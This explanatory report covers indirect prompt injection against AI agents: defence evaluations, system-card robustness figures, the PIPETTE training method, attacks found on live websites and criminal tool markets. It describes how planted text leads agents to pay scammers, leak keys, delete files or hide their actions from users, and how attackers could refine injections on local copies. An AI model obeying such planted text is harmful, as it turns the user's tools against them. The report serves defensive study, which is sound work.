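Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these systems rests mostly on tests against fixed lists of attacks, as it did for the defences that failed in 2025. But unlike those defences, code that forbids a payment will forbid it however the planted email is worded, so searching over wordings doesn't help the attacker. The attacker has to either find a harmful action that the rules permit or influence the rules themselves.

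Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the task requires. A language model writes the rules, and ordinary code enforces them. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed around the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but it was a single handwritten template with no automated search. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the lower rate suggests that the template was weak. The researchers call the result one small data point.

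*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against a more persistent attacker, a model that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a target. Every configuration that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence, but only for the narrow job of checking replies for secrets that the developer has listed in advance. Software can't as easily tell whether an unusual payment is what the user wanted.

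Developers can also combine a hardened model with outside defences. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with all of its external protections switched on. Their search succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor, also in 80 scenarios. Half of their successful searches, or about 36, needed no more than 22 queries. The attacker, the model and the protections all differ between the two tests, so the drop can't be credited to the outside defences alone.

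## Are newer models harder to attack?

A newer model can have a lower attack success rate because it resists attacks better, or because its developer tested it with different attacks. Most published figures come from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Developers often change these tests from one card to the next, so the fairest comparisons are between old and new models tested on the same attacks in a single card. In those comparisons, the newest models resist attacks much better, although most of the attacks weren't designed to beat them.

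### Anthropic's system cards

In late 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Rates for rival models reached 92%. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

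Comparing figures from different cards can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, and gives a success rate of 7.03% in coding for the later Opus 4.8. A change of test or attacker is a likelier explanation for the difference than the newer model being easier to attack.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes results for Opus 4.8 on the same tests. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer use tests, and ten in the browser tests.

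| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Without safeguards, the success rate per attempt in coding fell by a factor of about 13, but the number of coding scenarios broken fell only from 23 to 13. The new model therefore hinders an attacker who has one attempt much more than an attacker who has 200.

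The coding and computer-use attacks come from Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. For the coding test, Gray Swan optimised the attacker on earlier models and Anthropic ran it on the newer ones. The 7.03% for Opus 4.8 appears in the cards for both models, so the attacker apparently stayed the same. Using the same attacker makes the comparison fairer, but it also favours Opus 5 because nobody tuned the attacks against that model. Professional red-teamers produced the browser attacks, and Anthropic selected which attacks to use in advance. The zero in the last column therefore covers only existing attacks, and an attacker who could study the safeguards might do better.

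The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. These safeguards provided most of Opus 4.8's protection in the browser but added little in computer use.

Computer-use results may allow a longer comparison, across three models. VentureBeat reports that attackers broke Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which matches 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If the test stayed the same, the number of scenarios broken went from 11 to 7 to 1 without safeguards and from 8 to 8 to 1 with them, so the improvement with safeguards came only with Opus 5.

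More capable models aren't always more robust. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Sonnet 5 was also more robust than Opus 5 in that test.

### Thirteen models in one competition

A public competition gives a broader comparison, because the same people attacked models from many developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan ran the competition, and several developers of the tested models helped design or sponsor it.

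Participants planted text in a tool result, a file or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action the agent had to take. An attack counted only if the agent also hid what had happened from the user, so the success rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took that action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other criteria, giving it an overall success rate of 8.5%, the highest in the competition.

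Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. On most models, successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Attacks succeeded less often on larger Claude models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which agrees with Anthropic's results for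 Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

They then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, and added Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at most 369 had, and even if all of those worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the others would be about 36%, so Gemini 3 Pro was still harder to break with these attacks.

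The choice of attacks can greatly affect the results of such a test. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44 to 81% of tries against the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. If a developer tests a new model with attacks collected from weak ones, the model will look very secure even if other attacks would work on it.

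### The same attacks on rival models

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from later rounds of the competition, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. OpenAI's figures, from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), use 1,810 attacks from two rounds. The table shows the estimated chance of success within 15 attempts.

| Model | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
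|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |

Each developer's newest model here is roughly three times harder to break than the one before it. The two columns aren't directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's. If Astra's advantage over Sol were the same on Anthropic's set, its rate there would be about 6%. That would still be higher than Opus 5's 2.0%, even though OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards and Anthropic tested its own models without them. This estimate is rough because an improvement on one set of attacks may not carry over to another.

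Repeated attempts helped less than they would if every scenario were equally vulnerable. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. As in earlier tests, the successes were probably concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

### Does training on successful attacks help?

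Both companies train their models to resist injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its previous models are "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red. But on the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.5. The model seems to have learned to resist attacks like GPT-Red's without becoming much more resistant to indirect injections written by people.

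The results for Astra are more encouraging. It failed against 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 3.77% for Sol, an 18-fold drop. On the Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two measures count attempts differently, but converting them to a common basis wouldn't close the gap between the two drops. Training against GPT-Red therefore appears to help against attacks from other sources, though much less than against GPT-Red's own. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and limited in its use of injections hidden in images, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

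A defender can also train on too many attacks of the same kind. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. In the underlying study, *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, both described earlier, against two small open models on 560 pairings from AgentDyn and kept every text that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairings and produced 7,132 texts, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

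They then trained separate copies of each model on each collection, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning taught the model to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Finally, they attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo pairings with three methods not used in training: a fixed attack that imitates chat-template markers, the tree search TAP, and a genetic search. The table shows how many pairings the most successful method broke in each case. The last column is for texts from the researchers' own attack program.

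| Model and training | RL-Hammer's texts | PISmith's texts | PIPETTE's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two pairings, so the finding depends mostly on the gap between 11 and 19. Zorz also points out that simple attacks had already broken all 40 pairings on an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than a random sample would give.

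Size alone isn't the problem, since PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three on both models, with 8,299 texts for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence every time. He and colleagues think the other two programs mostly reworded a few tricks. To test this, they had a language model describe the trick in each text, listed the recurring ones, and measured how well that list explained attacks from outside the collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports their explanation, but PIPETTE's attacker earned rewards based on the same kind of score, so the measure may favour it.

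The fine-tuned models look safest in the table, partly because some of them stopped completing many ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's texts reduced the share of these tasks that the Llama model completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. An agent that abandons its task whenever it reads an instruction in an email is hard to hijack, but it is also not very useful.

### Teaching a model which words were the mistake

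The PIPETTE defence resembles RETA, described earlier, in making the agent check that each action serves the user's request. It adds a way to show the model which parts of its output to change. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection, so the program can calculate the probability of each token twice, once after a note telling the model to ignore the injection and once after a note telling it to obey:

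$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

Suppose the email assistant starts to write "Lighthouses", and this word has a probability of 0.01 with the note to ignore and 0.5 with the note to obey. The score is −3.9, so training makes the word less likely. If the word "ferry", from a genuine message, has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, its score is +1.4 and training makes it more likely. A single reward for the whole task can't treat the two words differently. The program adds these scores, within limits, to the ordinary reward. The deployed agent receives neither note.

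With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before. The full defence also held up against searches of up to about 250 attempts per pairing.

| Target | TAP, undefended | TAP, with PIPETTE | Genetic search, undefended | Genetic search, with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
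| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

Both searches used an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions for beating PIPETTE in particular, so a stronger attacker might break more.

The undefended columns also show that newer models aren't always safer. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and is older than the other two, yet it was by far the hardest to hijack. This may be partly because it is a poor agent that completes only 40% of ordinary tasks. GPT-OSS-20B was the easiest to hijack, even though OpenAI had trained it to prioritize trusted instructions.

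### The contest of compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by Howe and colleagues, examines how much more computing power attackers need for search when a developer uses more for adversarial training. Suppose a developer doubles the computing power it uses for adversarial training. The developer gains ground if attackers must then triple theirs to succeed as often as before, but loses ground if they need only 30% more.

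Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage on every model they studied, although defenders might eventually gain it as models trained this way get larger. Without such training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Most of their experiments used classification tasks and models far smaller than today's best, so the exact rates may not apply to agents with tools. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, measuring the computing power an attack needs instead of counting its attempts. It too found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

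These studies compare rates of return, but budgets matter too. Few attackers could match what OpenAI spent on GPT-Red, and every user of the trained model benefits from that spending. A developer might therefore stay ahead of attackers even if they get more from each dollar.

A developer can also try to defend a model by giving it more computing power while it runs. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, without adversarial training for the tasks. The share of successful attacks fell, in many cases almost to zero, though there were important exceptions. The researchers also devised new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

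*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences, based partly on tests of models that take both images and text. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, models that are already robust would gain the most from reasoning, and training on attacked inputs would make later reasoning more effective.

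In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. For Opus 5, the rates with and without reasoning were close in all three tests. Longer reasoning is evidently not a dependable defence for agents, because its effect on the same model can reverse from one environment to another.

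### Fewer successes per attempt, more harm in total

The total harm from planted text depends on more than the model's resistance:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times s \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of times agents read a planted text, $s$ is the share of those readings that end in success, and $h$ is the average damage per success. System cards report only $s$. On GPT-Red's indirect injections, $s$ fell 18-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If agents read planted texts six times as often and the average success did three times as much damage, total harm would be unchanged.

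Both $N$ and $h$ tend to rise as agents improve. An attacker can make an assistant that only summarises email add a remark about lighthouses, but if the assistant can also pay invoices, the attack can lose its user's money. Adding a web browser exposes the assistant to text from millions more strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and external content than through direct messages. When OpenAI described its attacker for Atlas, it acknowledged that a more helpful browser agent is also a more valuable target. Nikhil Kandpal, who helped create GPT-Red, says of models with more autonomy that "the blast radius also grows".

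A single good attack can also work far more often than the average success rate suggests. Single attempts from Anthropic's set of Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. If 10,000 agents running that model read a web page containing a typical text from the set, it would hijack about 20 of them. But an attacker can first search for a text that works and plant only that one. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. At that rate, a page with a proven text could hijack about 5,000 of the 10,000 agents, if all of them were doing the task the attacker designed it for.

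## Do real attackers use automated search?

A proven text like that is valuable to an attacker, and researchers have shown that a program can find one. It is harder to establish whether criminals run such programs, because news about real attacks tends to mix up three claims. There is good evidence that live websites and real emails contain planted instructions, and fair evidence that attackers share or buy tools for making them. The evidence is very thin for the claim that matters most here, which is that attackers run automated searches, repeatedly trying a text, scoring the result and revising it.

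### What researchers find on live websites

In April 2026, Google reported a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. A program first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google then used Gemini to classify the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The later steps were needed because most pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

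Many of the real injections were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work. It also saw little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Attackers who haven't started using published attacks are probably not searching for better ones.

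The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, which can vary a good deal. The increase suggests growing interest, but it doesn't show how people wrote the texts.

In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten examples that the security firm Forcepoint had found using a similar list of phrases. One contained step-by-step instructions for an agent to send \$5,000 through PayPal. Others look more like jokes by site owners, such as a request for a poem about corn. Another requests a secret API key, but it may belong to a puzzle, because it also tells the agent not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani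 treats all ten as attacks, but he had to infer their purpose from the text.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, counts 22 techniques that attackers have used to build injections on live pages. One of those pages, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, carried a scam advertisement for "military glasses" and hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attacker used several injection methods at once. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real advertisement checker.

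### A live injection in a test agent

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) goes further by testing whether live injections work. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. Text positioned off the visible screen told agents they had to buy a \$3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. The same claim appeared in metadata that search engines read.

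Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Those four are 15% of the models tested, which is not an estimate of the share of agents visiting the site that would pay. Zscaler had removed all spending limits to measure the worst case. It also reports only whether each model paid, so a model that pays on one visit in twenty could easily have been recorded as not paying.

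A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official address. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site as official. GPT-5.4 did so when it had other web pages but not the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it had only the fake page. No model made the mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

The wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent paid into it. Card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet. Even so, the test suggests that an attacker may not need automated search to fool weaker models. Search is more useful against models that ignore blunt requests, as GPT-5 mostly did in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues.

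### Shared templates and tools for sale

Sewani found the same injection templates on several domains and takes this as a sign of organised tooling. It could be, but people also copy text from each other's websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google did find one elaborate promotional injection that an automated search-engine optimisation program seemed to have written.

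Zscaler has better evidence of a single operator working at scale. It traced the payment scam to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site with a different pretext. According to SC Media, the payment code was heavily commented, as AI-generated code typically is. A language model may have helped build the site, but that doesn't mean a program tested and improved the injection. The ten pretexts could serve as a crude experiment if the operator compared their earnings and kept the best, but Zscaler doesn't report that.

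In August 2026, the news site eSecurity Planet reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The revised article, Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), credits the security firm Proofpoint and adds that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. The original source, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, had reached the press by 30 July.

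Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering four generators, for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about \$150 a month. In the examples, the tools put an instruction where software will read it but a person won't, such as in white text on a white background or in the description attached to an image. Calendar invitations can be especially convenient for attackers because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may summarise them before the user has accepted.

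As Proofpoint describes them, these tools fill templates. Its account doesn't mention them trying a text on a target model, scoring the result or revising the text. Proofpoint says criminals are "testing" where to hide instructions, but it doubts that an agent would process the text in one PDF as intended. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) also reports that the sellers' methods are still experimental. A generator could contain a hidden search, but a seller whose program tested its texts against current models would have good reason to advertise that.

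The price of computing doesn't explain the lack of automated search. At the \$3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, \$150 would rent a GPU for 50 hours, and AutoPI tried its whole catalogue of techniques on AgentDojo in 29 hours. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

### The nearest thing to a loop

Sewani raises the possibility that one of Forcepoint's ten texts is a probe. Someone may have spread a harmless injection widely to find out which AI systems obey it before using a more damaging one. That would be a form of testing, but it would help the attacker choose victims for an existing text rather than improve the text.

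*From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*, a study of underground forums by another security firm, Bitsight, comes closer to showing that real attackers use automated search. It says that jailbreaks are turning into repeatable workflows that include "testing, and retry logic". This is evidence that some attackers automate repeated attempts. But retrying can mean sending the same text again or switching to another model, without using the failed attempt to write a better prompt. Jailbreakers also see every reply, so their workflows don't show that anyone can automate repeated attempts with a planted email.

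Criminals have the skills to build programs that run language models in a loop. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes one such program, on sale in a forum that Bitsight monitors. The buyer supplies stolen keys for commercial models, a budget and a list of targets, and the program searches the targets for weaknesses by itself. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight can't verify. The program looks for flaws in ordinary software, not for prompts, but its developers would need few new skills to build a prompt search.

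### Why a live search is harder

An automated search in a laboratory gets feedback after every attempt. Willison, writing about Google's red team in January 2025, describes a method that adds random tokens to an injection and checks whether a score goes up or down. An attacker who plants an injection in an email gets no such score. If the attacker wants money or data, they know the attack worked when it arrives, but a failure could mean that the agent refused, that a filter removed the text, or that no agent read it.

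An attacker who can only count successes learns slowly. Suppose 50 agents read the attacker's web page each day, and a typical injection works in 0.2% of readings. One success then takes 500 readings on average, or ten days. Testing 100 versions with 500 readings each would take 1,000 days, and each version would succeed only about once, which is too few to reliably tell the good versions from the bad ones.

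This problem is smaller when the target returns a decision to the attacker. Someone who submits a scam advertisement learns whether the reviewer approved it, and can change the hidden text and submit again. A job applicant can do the same with hidden text in a CV by applying to many employers that use the same screening software. If attackers are using live search anywhere, automated reviewers are a likely target. The scam page that Unit 42 found used several methods at once, but an attacker who can't test them separately might also do that.

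Real attackers also usually don't know what the user will ask for, whereas the AutoPI experiments gave the attacker the exact task. The operator of the Python scam partly solved this problem by filling the page with terms that a developer's agent would search for when trying to install the fake library or fix an error. Most agents that arrived would therefore have roughly the task the injection was written for.

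Repeated attempts also risk exposing the attacker. They can lead to an account ban or show up in the application's logs, and every version on a public page is evidence that a scan like Google's can find. Developers may also retrain models and add filters during the search. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and then leave. A text that took weeks to find on a live service may therefore stop working after the next update.

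### Practising on a copy

Most of these difficulties disappear if attackers can test attacks on their own copy of the agent. Many agents are open source, so anyone can install one, connect it to a fake inbox and read every tool call it makes. The attacker chooses the user's task, sees each failure and can stop the software from updating. Mao and colleagues attacked two production coding agents this way. Zscaler's test agent would also be useful to an attacker, because it can score a malicious page against 26 models before the page goes online.

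Account bans are also becoming easier to avoid. Help Net Security reports that, between February and August 2026, skilled members of the forums Bitsight studied increasingly turned to open-weight models. They can run these on rented servers, where no provider checks requests, keeps logs or closes accounts. Some members also remove the models' tendency to refuse. Attackers who want a closed model can use stolen keys, so that someone else's account gets banned. One reseller offered an open-weight model for \$0.053 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the official price.

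A copy is less useful to the attacker the more it differs from the real application. The attacker may not know the application's system prompt, filters or even model, and attack texts found on one model often fail on another. A popular coding agent is easy to copy because people install it on their own computers, but a bank's private assistant is much harder because the attacker has to guess at nearly everything around the model.

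### How much can silence tell us?

Suppose we give a probability $q$ to the claim that some attackers run automated searches, and researchers would have noticed with probability $d$ if they did. If researchers report nothing, the updated probability $q'$ follows from

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,(1-d)$$

Starting from $q$ = 30%, a lack of reports lowers the probability to 4% if researchers would notice 90% of the time, but only to 28% if they would notice 10% of the time. Nobody has measured $d$, the chance that researchers would notice, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

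Google and Forcepoint searched for stock phrases, so they were most likely to find attacks that nobody had optimised. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, the texts that beat GPT-5 resembled material that the user's task would normally involve. A scan for familiar commands could easily miss such texts, and Google acknowledges that its scan might miss uncommon patterns. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, and a crawl of public pages can't include private email or calendars, where an attacker would send a text meant for one victim.

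Researchers who find an injection usually can't tell how the attacker produced it. A rewriting search like TAP runs on the attacker's machine and produces an ordinary paragraph that a person could have written. Researchers also rarely learn which injections succeed. Unit 42 ranks attacks by what the attacker is trying to do because it has "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques work. Some injections include instructions for the agent to hide what it has done, so the victim may not know there was an attack to report.

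The lack of reports is stronger evidence that ordinary criminals don't use automated search than that skilled attackers don't. Researchers read the forums where ordinary criminals buy their tools, and by mid-2026 they had found template generators there but no search programs for planted injections. A capable group that searched on its own machines and sent the result to a few victims would leave very little for these researchers to find. Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated as criminals automate more of their work.
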